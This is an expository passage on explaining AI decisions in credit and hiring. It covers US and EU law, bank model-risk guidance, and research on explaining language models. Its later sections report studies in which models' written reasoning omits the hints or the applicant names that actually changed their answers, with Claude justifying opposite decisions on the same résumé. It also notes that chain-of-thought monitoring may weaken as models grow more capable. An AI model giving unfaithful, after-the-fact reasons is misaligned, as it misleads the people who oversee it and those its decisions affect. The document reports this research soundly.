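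The Bureau used to explain what the rule meant for complex models. In its *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), it told lenders that used AI not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the reasons listed there were inaccurate or not specific enough. According to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, the Bureau withdrew this circular on May 12, 2025, along with the 2022 circular on complex algorithms that TruEra had described to lenders. The circulars only interpreted the rule, which still applies. The Bureau did not change the section on notices when it amended Regulation B in 2026.

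A lender sends the notice after the decision, so the rule does not require anyone to understand the whole model in advance, but the lender must have a way to produce accurate reasons before it refuses its first applicant. If a vendor's model cannot provide those reasons and the lender has no reliable method of its own, the lender can't lawfully use the model to refuse people, even if it does well on outcome tests. This is the best legal argument for considering explanation early, though it concerns individual refusals, not whether the model is fair.

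### The €10 phone contract

European law requires a fuller explanation. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), the company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the full judgment, available from the legal database BAILII, the information that Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer nevertheless suggested that her credit was very good.

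The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. An Austrian court had to work out what this meant, and the expert it appointed wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

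The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so giving only a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed her result might be sufficient. This is close to the counterfactual explanations Wachter and colleagues proposed.

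A list of inputs like that in an American notice would probably fall short of this standard, because the customer must be able to understand how the company used her data as well as which data it used. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list of minimum disclosures, so a customer who gets a short explanation may still be unable to check whether it is true.

The ruling on trade secrets partly makes up for this. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a company's trade secrets, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. An authority with the formula and the data could check the company's explanation better than the customer could, if it had the staff and expertise.

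The vendor was the company that had to explain the score. The GDPR places the duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. In an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's summary, explains that this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A bureau that scores people from its own files can therefore owe them an explanation even though another company refused them. If a lender licenses software and runs it on its own applicants' data, the lender will usually be the controller and have to explain the result.

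The GDPR also requires a controller that collects data from a person for this kind of automated decision to tell her about the logic involved when it collects the data, before any decision is made. She receives this information earlier than she would receive an American notice, but it is only a general account of how the system will use her data. This rule does not require the company to explain the model to its own reviewers before they test it.

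### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Test and document the system, make its output interpretable for deployers, and write instructions that cover its accuracy and limits | Public bodies and credit-scoring users, among others, assess the effects on people's rights |
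| During use | Monitor the system's performance | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs and tell people that they are subject to it |
| After a decision | – | On request, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to a person it seriously affects |

A bank that buys a credit-scoring system has to explain its decisions using information that comes largely from the vendor. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies commonly record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds that produced a particular result.

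A bank that builds its own system has the evidence, but it also has more duties because it is both provider and deployer. A buyer can also become a provider if it substantially modifies a vendor's system or puts its own name on it.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for systems in areas such as employment and credit, but the EU postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the obligations in the Act's main sections on high-risk systems will now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same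 dates.

It is less clear when people can start to use the right to an explanation under Article 86. That article is outside the postponed sections, and the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026 has passed. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. A lender could argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until December 2027.

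Once it applies in full, the Article 86 right will matter most when a person makes the final decision, because it also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. The GDPR right covers fully automated decisions, although the SCHUFA ruling extends it to some scores that other companies rely on heavily. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

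The Act's duties for vendors come closer than any of the American rules to requiring explainability before use. A vendor will have to make its system transparent enough for buyers to interpret the output and use it properly. However, the Act does not ban black boxes or require that a buyer be able to follow the whole calculation. It also requires the vendor to test the system before selling it, but does not require the explanation to come before the tests.

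### Validating a bought model

Bank supervisors care more about whether a model works than about what an applicant learns about it. In the United States, their main document from 2011 was SR 11-7, which described how banks should develop, validate and monitor models. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

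Under the new guidance, validation has three parts. The bank assesses the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense, compares its output with what happened, and monitors it as conditions change. Explanation is an optional element of the first part. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical.

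A bank could therefore validate a boosted-tree model by comparing its predictions with those of a logistic regression and with actual defaults, without using SHAP or LIME. It would still have to review the model's design and data. The guidance also treats complexity as a source of risk, which gives the bank some reason to prefer a readable model.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent need can use the model earlier, but it should then pay more attention to the model's limits and consider extra controls, such as restricting its use. The guidance therefore supports testing a model before use more clearly than explaining it before use.

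The guidance covers models that a bank buys, even if the vendor withholds code, data or methods. The regulators still describe it as sound practice for the bank to understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance, and to compare its results with real outcomes. The bank can have an outside party validate the model.

The guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to legal violations or unsafe practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the previous guidance was meant for banks with $1 billion or more. The change leaves out many of the smaller banks that depend most on vendors, unless their models expose them to unusual risk.

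The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own, because the regulators consider both too new and fast-changing to cover. Banks have to rely on their general risk management for these systems. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced plans to ask for information about how banks use them. The bulletin also cancelled the OCC's 2021 handbook on model risk management, which had stressed explainability, and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

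Regulation B's commentary still contains a narrower validation requirement, for credit scoring systems that use an applicant's age. A lender may use age to predict default only if the system is statistically sound and does not count old age against the applicant. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) makes the lender responsible for validating such a system on its own data. If the system was built from data pooled by several lenders, the lender must validate it once its own data become available. For this, the lender needs evidence about its own borrowers rather than an explanation from the vendor.

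### Discrimination by lenders and vendors

The same 2026 rule changed what counts as discrimination in lending. Regulation B had long recognised disparate-impact claims, which challenge a practice for its discriminatory effect, whether or not the lender intended it. The Bureau now says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow such claims. The rule still prohibits a lender from using a neutral-looking input as a proxy if someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

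Under this rule, a low adverse impact ratio is no longer enough for a claim by itself, and neither is a SHAP chart that identifies census blocks as the cause, because neither shows what anyone intended. Records of why the developers chose the input would be better evidence, and the vendor usually holds them. The rule also removes the step where an accuser could win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

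In May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the Bureau in Washington over the rule, arguing that the Act itself permits disparate-impact claims. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so it took effect on July 21. Written arguments are due to continue until January 12, 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second suit, filed in Massachusetts on October 29 by the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations.

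The rule also does not cover every law. The CFPB points out that the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under federal employment law and under the Fair Housing Act, which matters to mortgage lenders. The Justice Department's opinion against the four-fifths rule concerned the federal guidelines and did not overturn the Court's decisions.

The most prominent challenge to a vendor has come in employment law. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. Every application failed. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

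In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the disparate-impact claims in *Mobley v. Workday* to continue but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. Workday had argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the decisions. The judge reasoned that if employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others, as Mobley alleged, Workday could be liable as their agent. She distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort candidates by its own rules.

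In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people aged 40 and over can join if Workday's tools denied them a recommendation. That July, she included applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. These rulings did not decide whether the tools discriminated or release employers from their own duty not to discriminate.

The case reached this stage without Mobley having to explain how Workday's tools worked. The applicants could support their disparate-impact claims by comparing recommendation rates, as Bommasani and colleagues did for pymetrics. An explanation might help them identify the cause of a gap, or help Workday justify its methods, but employment law does not require one before the tools can be used.

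## Whether large language models can be explained before they are trusted

Some of the newest hiring tools run on large language models, which read a résumé as text instead of a row of inputs. Lenders are interested in them too. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports that language models usually predict default from tables of data less well than established models do, but can extract useful information from text.

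### Why methods built for tables fit badly

LIME and SHAP explain one number, such as a 40% risk, by dividing it among a fixed list of inputs. A language model that writes an answer to a long document has no such number or list. Sarpong and Commey point out that the user first has to choose what to explain, which could be the probability of one word, the probability of the whole answer, or whether the answer was correct. The user also has to choose what counts as an input, which could be part of a word, a sentence, a document, or the standing instructions that a company adds to every request.

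Long texts require much more computation. If a résumé has 40 sentences, calculating exact Shapley values for them would require the model to score about 1.1 trillion shortened versions of the résumé.

Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP* that Shapley values then no longer reliably add up to the prediction. The calculation adds and subtracts the score of each shortened text, and these normally cancel out. They don't cancel out if the model rates the same shortened résumé at 50% the first time and 40% the second. One remedy is to save the first score for each version of the text and reuse it. The Shapley values then add up, but they explain scores that the model might not give again.

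Customers who use a model over the internet have fewer ways to explain its answers. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) notes that they cannot use gradient methods, which need the model's internal calculations, and must pay for every altered text they submit. It proposes getting the closed model's answer once, then using a smaller open model to work out which parts of the text mattered. This is much cheaper, but Rudin's objection to imitations applies, because the smaller model may arrive at the same answer in a different way.

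Unlike a credit model, which is built for one task, a language model can be instructed to do many. An explanation of how it screens job applications from engineers reveals little about how it summarises loan files, and its developer may not know that anyone uses it for either task. The new US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI and gives banks no specific method for dealing with this problem.

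### The reasons a model writes

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model generates this reasoning too, and it may leave out whatever actually decided the answer, even though it reads like a plain-language explanation of the case at hand.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether the reasoning a model writes out includes what influenced its answer. Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length does not indicate a more faithful explanation.

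*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had little to do with model size.

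A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6%. The two procedures disagreed much more about some hints than others. (The table leaves out the sixth kind, which only changed the order of the answers.)

| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
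| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A label on the question gives this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model can mention the professor but attribute its answer to something else. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost double its rate in the earlier study in 2025, but Young thinks more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and changes to the model could account for the difference.

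Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less than someone who also sees the reasoning. By a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in the models' reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their answers only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in the reasoning 93% of the time and never in the answers.

These results are better than the 2025 ones, but they may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. The hints, such as a note about the answer key, were also more obvious influences than an applicant's name, and a model can justify rejecting a résumé in more ways than it can justify a wrong answer in chemistry.

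### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied this case by giving language models real résumés from people in information technology and asking whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a black or white man or woman. Every request also included one of four wordings of an instruction not to discriminate, and the results below are averages over all four.

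With a simple request, the gaps in interview rates were about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap between black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model. For three leading commercial models that answered only yes or no, it rose to between 6 and 9 points. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but it returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

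The largest gaps reached 12 points. They always favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. The racial gaps in pymetrics's models went in the opposite direction. Meta's text contained phrases about diversity, but removing them made little difference.

The researchers searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet more closely in a setting where it recommended black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns reversed the decision, but the reasoning never mentioned the influence of these changes. Some of the reversals may have been due to chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same request, but chance would not produce such a consistent gap.

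Claude evaluated the same résumé, which described a long career in military and government computing, under two names. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, Claude described the experience as transferable and recommended an interview. When the applicant was named Todd Baker, Claude cited the same experience, along with an outdated résumé format, as reasons to reject him. Either explanation would satisfy a manager who read it alone, and the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

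Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model's written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs the steps to find the answer, as in a hard calculation. A model can screen a résumé without such steps, so the plausible reasons it gives may not be how it reached its decision.

### Finding and editing a concept inside a model

A second approach examines a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it reads each word, rather than what it writes. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in these numbers, so that the activations shift one way when a concept is present and the other way when it is absent. To find a direction for race, Karvonen and Marks ran each model on invented decision problems that differed in the race of the person described. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other.

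Finding such a direction does not prove that it affects anything. A model that has read millions of names will probably register which ones are more common among black Americans, whether or not it uses this to choose candidates. To find out, the researchers changed the activations and looked at the decisions again:

$$v' = v - \bigl(\langle v, u\rangle - b\bigr)\,u$$

Here $v$ is the list of activations, $u$ is the direction for race (scaled to a length of 1), and $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far the activations lie along that direction. $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages, so if the averages are 4 and −2, $b$ is 1. Résumés that would have scored 3.5 and −1.5 along this direction now both score 1. The parts of the activations at right angles to the direction don't change. The researchers did this for both race and gender, at every word and in every layer.

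The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a historically black college's alumni group, which removing names would not hide. This is good evidence that the models' internal information about race had contributed to the gaps.

But the edit had side effects. The table shows each model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the share of candidates the model accepted when the request included realistic details.

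| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, which is hard to believe for Gemma-3 12B. Its overall acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, but closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by accepting more candidates from the group with the lower rate would raise the overall rate by only 6 points. The edit probably also made the model more lenient. An employer would need to check whether the extra candidates were good, which the study did not measure.

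Other attempts have been less successful. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) removed a gender direction from models that recommended books and films, and the recommendations then differed more between genders. An edit also covers only the traits someone thought to include. Like Karvonen and Marks, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that language models favoured black and female candidates, but it also found that they penalised disabled ones. Karvonen and Marks did not test for disability, and an edit for race and gender might leave that penalty in place.

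A developer also cannot confirm that an edit worked by looking at the direction again, because the edit gives every résumé the same value along that direction. Wang and colleagues ran into a similar problem with explanations based on attention. Karvonen and Marks counted interviews to confirm that their edit had worked.

### When the decisions look fair

Tripathy and Buckmann give the best argument for examining a model's internals even when its decisions look fair. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was associated with black or white Americans, and Gemma-3 12B treated the two groups alike. Yet the difference between the groups' activations grew through most of the model's layers. Adding an enlarged version of that difference to the activations in certain layers reversed nearly all the decisions they were testing. The effect was much stronger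 in one direction than in the other, and in another model, Qwen2.5, the opposite direction was stronger. They conclude that testing decisions is not enough.

They produced these reversals by multiplying the average difference by 5 to 40, which no applicant's name would do, so the reversals show what the information could do when enlarged, not what it does in ordinary use. Two of their other results are more worrying for a lender. Another language model, rewriting the instructions step by step, made the decisions biased against black applicants without openly asking for bias. Retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's numbers also produced consistent bias. A lender that adjusts a model or its instructions after an audit therefore cannot assume the audit's findings still hold.

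Karvonen and Marks had found gaps in the same model, Gemma-3 12B, when it was given realistic instructions for screening job candidates. A more thorough outcome test might also have caught the danger, at least for the instructions a lender plans to use.

### How readable the neurons are

Directions help only if a researcher already has a concept in mind. Someone who wants to discover which concepts a model uses has to examine its parts. The obvious ones are its neurons, units that each add a fixed pattern to the activations when they respond to something. For years many researchers thought this was hopeless because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained second models, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the mixtures, and studied those models instead.

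In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this had been a mistake. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, and that only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. An automated project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

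Others have found similar results. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in a related model, which a judge model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of only what triggers them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that models spread a single fact over many neurons, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

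So the parts look much more readable than they did a few years ago, but there are very many of them. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron responses with little harm to the model's predictions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous author inneratom-ai (2026), explains that this still leaves 320 neurons in each layer for every word or part of a word. For a résumé of 1,000 such pieces, a reader would face 320,000 responses per layer. inneratom-ai also tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. Caruana and colleagues had the same difficulty on a smaller scale with their hospital readmissions model.

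A readable explanation of what some neurons do can still be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many inspection methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It recommends testing each explanation against specific alternatives.

The most promising result for finding unknown faults comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Comparing the neurons of specially retrained models with those of the originals helped an auditor find behaviour that the retraining had hidden. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

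### What a buyer can do first

All of this inspection requires the model's weights, which a customer with only query access does not have. Karvonen and Marks could measure the gaps in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they tested their edit only on open-weight models. An employer that wants to inspect or edit its screening model must therefore run an open-weight model itself or persuade the vendor to do it.

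Query access allows a broader search for bias than comparing a few names. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates such a search. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might affect the tested model's decision. For each factor, it writes two versions of many applications, one with more of the factor and one with less. The program counts how often the decision changes in each direction and checks whether the difference could be due to chance. It then reads the tested model's reasoning in the cases where the decision changed, and reports the factor if the model gave it as a reason in no more than 30% of them.

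The researchers tried this on seven models and three tasks. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with black Americans, by about 3 to 5 points. In loan decisions, the search also found factors that earlier studies had not tested by hand, such as a formal writing tone, which two models preferred. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as too high in one and acceptable in the other. A US lender that copied such reasoning into a refusal notice could break the rule that the reasons it gives must be accurate.

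Grok 4.1 Fast's responses disclosed more. One factor related to race was mentioned in 67.5% of them, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. However, some responses mentioned an applicant's background only to dismiss it as irrelevant. The program counted these as disclosure, even though the model may still have been using the factor they dismissed.

This search partly addresses Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument about problems that nobody thought to test for. The employer no longer has to come up with the factors to test, because a language model proposes them, but it can miss some. It can also change more than the intended factor when it rewrites an application. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for reasons like this. When the researchers planted hidden biases in a model, the search found 85% of them.

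An employer that put explanation first would need to inspect a model and use the findings to predict whether it would be fair in use. Karvonen and Marks tried something close to this. They looked inside models that seemed fair in simple tests, to see whether features related to race and gender influenced the answer. Models with more such features tended to show larger gaps between groups when later tested under realistic conditions. But the researchers had few models and many ways to analyse them, and they could not consistently predict which instructions against bias would fail.

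An employer can test a model's outcomes first, even with only query access, but the test has to use the employer's real instructions. In Karvonen and Marks's study, models that would have passed a test using simple requests showed gaps of up to 12 points once the company's own description was added. The employer also has to repeat the test whenever it rewrites the instructions or the vendor changes the model, as Facchini's repeated audit showed. If the test reveals a gap, an employer that has the weights can then inspect the model to help find the cause and try a repair.
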